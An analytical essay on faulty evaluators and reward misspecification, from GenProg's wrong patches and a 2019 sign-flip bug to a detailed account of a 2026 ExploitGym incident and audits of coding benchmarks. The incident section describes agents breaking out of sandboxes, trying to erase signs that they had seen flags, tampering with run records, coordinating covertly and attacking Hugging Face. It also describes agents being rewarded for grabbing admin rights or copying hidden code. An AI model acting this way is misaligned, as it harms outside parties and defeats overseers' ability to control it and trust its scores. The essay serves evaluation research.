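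Peter Krcah saw almost the same exploit as the flipped brick when he bred simulated creatures to jump. Lehman and colleagues recount that he first rewarded the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, achieved by creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

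The brick and the pole both scored well because turning over raised a point that had started low. Krcah's code measured what he had chosen to measure, so his fault was misspecification. To tell whether the specification or the code was at fault in such a case, an investigator needs to know what the designer had written down before the run, because a video of the behaviour would not show this.

### How many GenProg repairs survived

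The largest case report on faulty test scripts concerns GenProg, a program repair tool that once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in programs such as the php interpreter and libtiff, a library for image files. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

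The intended task was to remove each defect without damaging the rest of the program. The written criterion was that the patched program give the correct output for every input in the test suite. Qi and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it meets this criterion and "correct" if it fixes the defect. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the right ones.

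| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches failed tests that they were supposed to have passed. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts didn't check the output, only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished without an error. A patched program could produce a damaged image and still pass. This weakness let through 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches. Qi and colleagues believe that the libtiff developers wrote these scripts.

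The script that ran the php tests was itself written in php, and GenProg's test harness ran it with the patched version of php, so each patch could change the behaviour of the program that was checking it. The harness also checked only part of the script's exit status, and that part was zero both when all the tests passed and when the script crashed. A patch that broke php badly enough to crash the script was therefore recorded as a success. The effect resembles reward tampering, although GenProg had no representation of the harness and kept whatever scored well.

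Of the 414 GenProg patches, 304 failed the written criterion but were accepted because the scripts did not enforce it (mis-implementation). Another 105 met the criterion but did not fix the defect, because the test suites exercised too little of the program (misspecification). The remaining five were correct. Correcting the scripts alone would have left 110 patches, more than 95% of them wrong.

The surviving wrong patches mostly removed code. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting one command that ends a function or the program early. Such a patch tends to pass the tests when one test exposes a fault in a feature and no other test uses that feature. In one libtiff defect, a badly written safety check against oversized numbers fired when it shouldn't. The patches removed the check, which reopened a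 known security hole that lets a remote attacker run code. Patches for other defects left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing files.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see whether the more elaborate tools achieved anything beyond deletion. With the corrected scripts, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, at least as many as any other tool.

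Qi and colleagues also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After two more tests were added, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space rarely contained a correct patch. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most defects caused just one test to fail, so the broken program already scored one point below the maximum, and partial progress did not raise the score.

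The wasted effort was mainly that of other researchers. Several teams spent time comparing and refining variants of GenProg, and Qi and colleagues argue that this work produced tools no better than Kali on these defects. One study even found that programmers needed less effort to maintain GenProg's patches than human-written ones, which is less surprising if most of the patches simply deleted code. In addition, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to a program's functions, so there was no bug to fix.

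Qi and colleagues had a motive to be harsh because they were presenting a competing tool. But for each incorrect patch they analysed, they published a test case that exposes it, so others can check their verdicts. They could do the analysis only because GenProg's developers had released their patches and test infrastructure. Another team did not supply its patches despite repeated requests, so Qi and colleagues had to leave its tool out of the analysis.

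This re-analysis gives a failure rate, which an anecdote can't. About 73% of GenProg's reported patches failed the tool's own criterion, but that rate applies to only one benchmark. RSRepair used the same test infrastructure as GenProg, and AE's patches show similar problems, so the results for the three tools are not three independent estimates.

### The sign error of 2019

GenProg's scripts passed bad work alongside good. A bug at OpenAI in 2019 was worse, because it made the worst work score highest. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict such choices, learned to give each continuation a score r. Reinforcement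 learning then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with a high value of

R = r − β · log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, and ρ is the probability under the original GPT-2. The second term penalises drift from the original model, with strength β. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty was part of the task definition, since the labellers judged the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When the team left it out of an experiment with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

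While refactoring code, which means reorganising it without intending to change its behaviour, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. At first sight, the second flip should have made things worse, because a reversed penalty rewards the model for drifting from the original model.

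The description makes sense if one flip reversed the whole of R and the other reversed the penalty inside it. Reversing R alone gives −r + β · log(π/ρ), which rewards both unhappy text and drift, so the result would be gibberish. Reversing the penalty inside R as well gives

−(r + β · log(π/ρ)) = −r − β · log(π/ρ).

The two flips of the penalty cancel out, and only the preference for happy text remains reversed.

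The paper also gives a formula for the best possible policy under such a penalty, which shows why the text stayed fluent. With the correct sign, the ideal model writes a continuation with a probability proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). The faulty sign changes this to ρ · exp(−r/β). Because ρ is still a factor and is tiny for gibberish, gibberish remains rare, and the model concentrates on natural-sounding text that labellers would rate as low as possible.

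The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore gave explicit text very low scores, which the bug turned into very high ones. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage.

Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. An automatic check for incoherent text would not have caught it, since the text was coherent. A check that the reward was rising would also have missed it if it used the flipped reward, which was rising as expected. The labellers were better placed to notice, but they could not halt training. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.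 In some of their experiments, labellers rated the model's latest outputs throughout training. With the sign reversed, low ratings in such a set-up would only have made the reward model better at identifying the text that labellers disliked, which training then favoured.

This is one of the clearest cases of mis-implementation in the literature. The intended task, the instructions and the formula were all sound, and the reward model had correctly learned that explicit text was unwelcome. A more accurate reward model would have made the output worse. In terms of the error formula, incorrect work passed more often than correct work, so training pushed the model away from the goal. The only loss that Ziegler and colleagues mention is the spoiled run.

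### CoastRunners, where the code worked

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat that circled a lagoon in the game CoastRunners, a case that involved no such bug. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

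While circling, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than it could have by completing the course. This is a case of misspecification, because the fault was OpenAI's choice of reward. The game and the training code both handled the points correctly.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which designers add to the main reward to guide learning. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's own score. A team can remove a faulty shaping reward and fall back on the main reward, but OpenAI had no other reward in place and would have had to write one.

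The two OpenAI cases also call for different checks. Ziegler and colleagues could have caught the sign error by scoring one cheerful and one explicit continuation before training, because the explicit one would have scored higher. The equivalent check for CoastRunners is to compare the score for finishing the race with the score for going in circles, but someone first has to think of the circling. Reading the code line by line could also have revealed the sign error, but it would not have helped with CoastRunners, where no line was incorrect.

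OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. This is plausible, because a person watching would have rated the behaviour poorly. But human feedback still has to pass through code, and the 2019 error shows that a bug in that code can reverse the feedback.

### Faults in human and learned judgement

The labellers can also be the weak point. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with labellers picking the best of several summaries. The resulting models copied whole sentences in 98% of cases for the news articles and 71% for the Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. If these preferences were a reliable measure of quality, the models would be far better than people at writing summaries.

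OpenAI's researchers did not believe this result, and say in their post about the work that they found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their doubts are supported by another comparison, in which labellers preferred a baseline that just copied the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries, and even to the trained model's.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. That would be misspecification, though fairly mild, because the researchers counted 29 of 30 copied news summaries as accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The second explanation is that labellers saved time by checking mainly whether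 a summary copied the text. In that case, they were applying a different criterion from the one in their instructions, which is mis-implementation by people instead of code. Both faults may well have occurred together.

Rogero summarises an April 2026 OpenAI post about why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a learned reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that did not, so the models trained on it learned to mention them. The reward model was meant to encourage a style of conversation but had picked up an irrelevant feature. If the description of the personality was sound, this was mis-implementation, even though no programmer had written faulty code.

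The goblins did little harm, but the fault spread further than the sign error had. OpenAI fine-tuned new models on outputs from the affected ones, and the new models learned the habit from that data. Repairing the reward model would not have removed the habit from the data.

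## The July 2026 ExploitGym incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, language-model agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get past a second check that OpenAI had never implemented. They had an answer that would have passed, but they believed this check would reject it. GenProg and the boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, exploited what their evaluators actually rewarded.

Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, which also published the text. The other is a technical report by OpenAI, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

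The METR team spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They worked from a dump of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and the classifications of their behaviour are therefore estimates.

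### Two conditions for success

The ExploitGym benchmark measures whether an agent can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built on flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must develop that input into an exploit, which here means an attack that runs code the agent has no permission to run.

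To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, a secret string stored where the agent cannot legitimately read it. A second agent must then review the full record of the run and confirm that the first agent got the flag by using the assigned flaw. Using an easier flaw in the same program or reproducing a published exploit does not count.

The second condition exists because real software often has several flaws. A captured flag shows that an agent can break into a program, but not how dangerous a particular flaw is, which a defender wants to know when deciding what to repair first.

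| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Across all seven models, 206 of 575 captured flags failed the second condition. An evaluator that checked only flags would have put Mythos Preview 8% ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead in successes was 31%. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that agents had usually come across a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one. In rarer cases, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another way in.

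The judge was fairly reliable on 58 runs that human experts had also assessed. A version built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed twice, both times accepting a run that had used a different flaw. These runs came from ordinary use of the benchmark, so the test is weak evidence of how reliable a judge would be against an agent that had set out to deceive it.

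### A check that existed only on paper

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag. According to METR, no model judge read the transcripts to see which flaw an agent had used. The written specification required both capturing the flag and using the assigned flaw, so the evaluator was implemented incorrectly. The agents' instructions told them to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge.

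The evaluator the agents believed they faced therefore matched the written specification, but the implemented one did not. Unlike the agent in the earlier example, which has no good reason to suspect a hidden time limit, these agents had excellent reasons for their belief. A careful human reader of the same documents would have reached the same conclusion.

The remaining check, the flag, was also faulty. An agent should have needed to break into the target to get the flag, but the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. The judge would have rejected a flag obtained this way had it been in place, and a secure flag would at least have forced agents to break in somehow, even without the judge. With both faults, any agent that knew the method could pass any task, including the impossible ones.

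### How the agents spent their time

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each agent was meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discards whatever the flaw affects. It found a place where it could leave messages for other agents and asked for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

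The method for producing flags came up within the first hour, and an agent later confirmed it against a real flag. At that point, every agent on the board could have submitted the flag for its task and received full marks.

The agents instead treated the flag as a danger. They expected the judge to find where the flag first appeared in a transcript and to fail any agent that had seen it before carrying out a proper attack. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. These warnings steered agents away from the flag, which was the only thing the evaluator checked.

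Agents on the board then tried to make illegitimate passes look legitimate and to remove the signs that an agent had seen the flag too early. While doing this, agents broke out of their test environment and tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. METR believes that such efforts made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

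The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, or anything else that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, and by the afternoon of 11 July it accounted for roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

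In days of work, the agents found no general way past the imagined judge. Complete success would not have raised any agent's score, because the flag alone earned full marks. METR did not look closely at what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, so some may have submitted the flag as a last resort and passed, though their days of work would not have contributed to the pass.

The mistaken belief also led agents to give up runs that they could have won. Some risked or abandoned their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Other agents urged one to end its run early for such an experiment, although it had much of its budget left. That agent believed that a flag had poisoned it and ruined its chances, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It could have passed by submitting that flag.

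It is harder to say how much the agents would have achieved on the problem as they understood it. METR credits the board with several technical advances that a single agent probably could not have made. But METR also found false alarms, conflicts and confident theories that were wrong. It could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### Why impossible tasks dominated the board

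METR calls a task impossible if nobody can build an exploit on the assigned flaw. The benchmark's designers did not intend to include such tasks. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it, and finding out whether it does can be very hard. Wang and colleagues lack a working exploit for some tasks, and acknowledge that some failures may be due to flaws that nobody could exploit.

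OpenAI reviewed its own evaluations and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

METR gives a higher figure, 30–40%, for the share of tasks that are impossible, and attributes it to "the authors", presumably the benchmark's. This seems odd at first, because the unsolved share should be larger, as it includes every impossible task and some that are merely difficult.

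The missing check may explain it. Suppose OpenAI counted a task as solved whenever a model submitted the right flag. A task with a useless flaw would then leave the unsolved list as soon as one model got in by another route. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, at least 71 of them must have left the list this way, and if 40% are, at least 161. These numbers are plausible because more than a third of the flags in Wang and colleagues' runs failed the second condition. Alternatively, the estimate of how many tasks are impossible may be too high. OpenAI does not explain in its report what it counted as a correct answer. If the missing check is the reason, some of the remaining 7% of tasks on the board may have been impossible too.

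Being given an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents from METR's report, but "tens of thousands" should mean at least 20,000. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, more than three times the number that used the board. METR cannot tell from its transcripts how the agents that did not use the board differed, because it received transcripts only from agents that had interacted with the board or taken part in the attack.

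An agent with an impossible task keeps running after others have solved theirs and stopped, so it has longer to find the board by chance. The figure of 93% may therefore partly reflect longer runs. OpenAI also found that participation rose with reasoning effort, a setting that determines how long a model may think. Because OpenAI chose this setting, task difficulty is less likely to explain that result, provided that the agents at each level had a similar mix of tasks.

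Both findings fit the earlier calculation in which a small share of impossible tasks takes up most of an agent's hours when the time limit is generous. The agents in that calculation only waste the extra time, whereas these agents used it to search for a way around the task, and each extra hour gave them another chance to find one.

### Workarounds that earned a reward in training

According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. After the incident, OpenAI searched the model's training history for the origins of its behaviour and found tasks in which the evaluator had rewarded a workaround.

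One of these tasks was broken. The agent had to publish a post on a test social network with a particular date and hour as its "updated" time, but the interface offered no way to set that time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights that it was not meant to have and changed the time itself. The time now matched the requirement, so the evaluator gave a positive reward. No legitimate action could have earned that reward, so the task could teach the model only to work around its limits.

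Another task, which had a legitimate solution, required the agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a weakness in the set-up that gave it access to the original, copied the program into its submission and received a reward. The evaluator could not distinguish an honest reconstruction from a copy. Blocking access to the original would have fixed the task without changing what it required.

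OpenAI also describes two impossible tasks from May 2026, but does not say that either agent earned a reward. One was a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, which the agent could not reach because it had no internet access. The other needed a protein database file that was missing. Both agents kept trying, and the second left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Notes like this grew into an earlier message board, which OpenAI wiped in early July along with the rest of that system's stored data.

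According to OpenAI, agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. They also cheated more overall, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

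These trends are what one would expect if the rewards had taught the model to look for workarounds, but they do not prove it. A model also becomes more capable during training and may find more workarounds for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the broken tasks. That would be difficult, because OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

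### Did the agents want answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Early press coverage, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, gave the same motive. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

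METR's figures come from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled each agent with one or more motives. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' runs, so at least 86 got both labels. When the model had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

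METR did not check these labels in detail, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. A record of another agent's run may contain a solution and may also show how the scorer treated it, so an agent could download the record for either reason.

METR's reading is more likely for most of the agents, given what they believed. Many were already convinced that their task had no solution, so they had little reason to steal one. The published criterion also rules out reproducing a known exploit. An agent that expected a judge to enforce that criterion would have expected a stolen answer to fail too, unless it could hide the source.

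OpenAI's interpretation fits some of the agents that led the effort. The search for access to Hugging Face seems to have started with an agent looking for records of runs on a similar benchmark. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later became one of the main coordinators, was trying to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. Agents that arrived in the busiest hour joined a project others had begun, so their motives may have been different.

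Locking away the answers would have removed the motive OpenAI described but not the one METR described. An agent trying to find out how it will be scored would still have reason to search anywhere that might hold the scoring code or a record of its results.

### Score-seeking and persistence

Both accounts describe agents pursuing a score. OpenAI adds persistence as a separate factor. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and they turned to forbidden methods more often as time went on.

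Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early in Wang and colleagues' experiments because they judged the assigned flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes on a task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. When given six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A model that gives up easily wastes little effort on impossible tasks but also abandons some it could have solved, so developers have good reason to train for persistence.

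Persistence explains why the agents kept going better than it explains what they did, since a persistent agent could have kept looking for a legitimate exploit. These agents focused on the scorer instead, and some weighed their options by expected result. One planned a risky trick but dropped it just before submitting. It estimated that its flag had an over 90% chance of being right, and thought the trick was more likely to ruin its run than to improve its score.

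A wish for a high score does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others run the dangerous experiments and then used the results. METR noticed no such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample cited helping their peers as a reason for joining the attack. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the board.

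The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasons here were that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same, and it did not mention the score.

The incident does not show how much each factor contributed. The score did not penalise long runs, so an agent aiming only for a high score had as little reason to stop as one that was unable to give up. The two would behave differently if long runs lowered the score, or if the agents knew that no judge would read their transcripts. Testing this would require experiments that vary what agents believe about their grader. The existing evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may omit some of what drives their behaviour.

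The expected score probably determined what the agents worked on, and persistence determined how long they kept at it. Without the impossible tasks, either would have become a problem in far fewer agents.

### What a correct evaluator would have changed

If OpenAI had run the judge, the agents' belief would have been true, but they would still have had the same impossible tasks, useless flags and reasons to attack Hugging Face. A correct evaluator would have protected OpenAI's measurements, because flags obtained without a proper attack would no longer have counted, but it would probably not have protected Hugging Face. The attempts at deception could also have changed the results, because an agent that fooled the judge would have gained a pass it could not have got otherwise.

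Telling the agents that only the flag counted would have saved more effort. They could have submitted it on the first night, and most of the later projects would have been unnecessary. But the scores would have been worthless, because they would have shown only which agents knew the method. Some agents had also reached the internet before the board existed, so telling them would not have prevented every breach.

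A flag that nobody could work out would have fixed the first condition. The agents with impossible tasks would then have had no way to pass. They would probably have kept searching, given how they behaved when they only believed that passing was impossible.

Removing the impossible tasks looks like the most effective change, because nearly all the tasks discussed on the board came from the unsolved group. However, nobody has a reliable list of which tasks are impossible. OpenAI could have dropped all 198 unsolved tasks, but some are probably just very hard, and a benchmark needs such tasks to measure the next generation of models.

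OpenAI could instead have given agents a way to report that a task was impossible. In all its transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none that did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would have solved the second problem, but it would have helped with the first only if the instructions had made reporting part of the task and the evaluator had given credit for it.

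OpenAI has tested remedies that don't change the evaluator. One is a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. When run on a set of transcripts from the incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products instead of the minimal instructions used for research models. This suggests that what the agents had been told about limits mattered a great deal, even on the same tasks. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so their effects can't be separated, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research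 set-up.

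## How often audits and run logs find faulty evaluators

Outside investigators examined OpenAI's version of ExploitGym only after agents had attacked another company. Auditors try to find a benchmark's faults earlier by checking its tasks one by one, attacking its tests, or reading the logs of agents' runs. They then report how much of the benchmark is faulty.

The published rates range from under 1% to almost 60%. Much of this spread comes from how auditors chose their samples, what they counted as a fault, and whether they looked for false passes or false fails.

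### Coding tasks that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. To pass a task, the agent must write a patch that makes the project's failing tests pass without breaking the others (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). OpenAI released the set in August 2024 to replace an older version in which some tasks were impossible.

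In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, citing flawed tests and solutions that had leaked into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026) also cites this result in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

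The audit found faults in 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the share of the whole benchmark as 59.4%, which would be 297 tasks. The true share is probably above 16%, because some of the 362 tasks the audit didn't cover may have the same fault, but it is probably well below 59%, because models usually pass the tests for those tasks, so the tests can't be rejecting much correct work.

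Models rarely fail a test that accepts almost anything, so a sample of frequently failed tasks will also contain few tests with this opposite fault.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 flawed (27.4% of the public tasks). Five experienced developers reviewed the same 286 tasks and found 249 flawed (34.1%).

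The 445 unflagged tasks count as sound in both percentages, so both are too low if the screen missed any faulty tasks. The two reviews agreed on 74% of the 286 tasks, but reviewers who picked 200 and 249 of them at random would still agree on about 65%.

The 30% includes errors in both directions. Some tests rejected working solutions or enforced requirements that the agent never saw, and others accepted incomplete solutions. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

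The best scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. The tests may have been lenient, or the model may already have known the expected solution, and the score doesn't show which.

A count of errors may not show whether they fail correct answers or pass wrong ones. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong reference answer would fail every correct solution, whereas an unclear question might affect only some solvers.

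### Tests that accept wrong work

False passes are harder to find, because a run that wrongly passes a weak test looks like any other success. Rajan searched for them in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a Claude model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, then wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem.

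Rajan ran the patches in each task's own environment. If a patch passed, a second program fed 6 to 12 inputs to both the patched code and the official fix. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix. One such patch for the web framework Django worked only for the exact file names in the test.

| Attacker | Differs from the fix on some input | Differs on an input the bug report describes |
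|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% of tasks | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, but the rate varies from 8% to 58% because stronger attackers find more holes in them. The last column is stricter because two valid fixes can differ on inputs not covered by the bug report. Without the comparison with the official fix, Rajan would have reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, because in three more tasks the only fix that passed was actually the correct one.

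These figures show what the tests allow, but ordinary agents may rarely take advantage of it. Rajan found that 134 systems with published results had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means, so it is only modest evidence that weak tests inflate scores.

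The developers of SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, released the runs used to fine-tune a coding model. They had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these runs. In 19.4%, the patch behaved differently from the official fix on a case the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. One wrong fix checked for the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

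Even a few percent can be harmful, since the earlier selection example began with bug-fitting errors in only 0.1% of outputs. The damage such patches do depends on whether training can generalise from them. A patch that recognises the test's seeds contains a trick the model could reuse, while a good-faith but incomplete fix may not.

Rajan's study has limits. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Claude models wrote the attacks and the comparison inputs, and no person labelled the training examples. The comparison with the official fix is stronger evidence than a model's opinion alone, because anyone can rerun it.

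Software maintainers apply a broader standard than any of these tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They also rejected 32% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate for AI patches was still about 24 percentage points below the test score.

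Not all of these rejections reveal a false pass. Some patches failed to fix the bug, but others had poor style, which counts against the tests only if the task was to write code that the project would accept. The choice of standard greatly changes the estimate of a model's ability. Based on the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but based on the maintainers' verdicts, it could reach that success rate only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

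The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that did nothing and still passed some tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. This can happen when a customer asks for something the company's policy forbids, because refusing the request and doing nothing leave the same booking records. Running an agent that does nothing is therefore an easy first check on any benchmark.

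### Scores that were too low

CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Anthropic writes that the score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Because the scaffold also changed, faulty grading may account for only part of the 53-point increase.

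*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, separates the effect of a new scaffold from the effect of corrected grading. The new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and corrected grading raised it to 95%. Fixing the faulty evaluator therefore accounted for 17 of the 53 percentage points gained.

The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to allow for small variations. When all three runs gave identical results, the range shrank to a single value and rounding counted as an error. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that was marked wrong for answering 96.12 instead of 96.124991. In other tasks, vague wording allowed several valid readings, but the grader accepted only one.

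Another task was impossible because it needed a dataset that was no longer online, even though the developers had checked every task by hand to avoid this problem. A one-off audit can't protect a benchmark from later changes to the outside websites it depends on.

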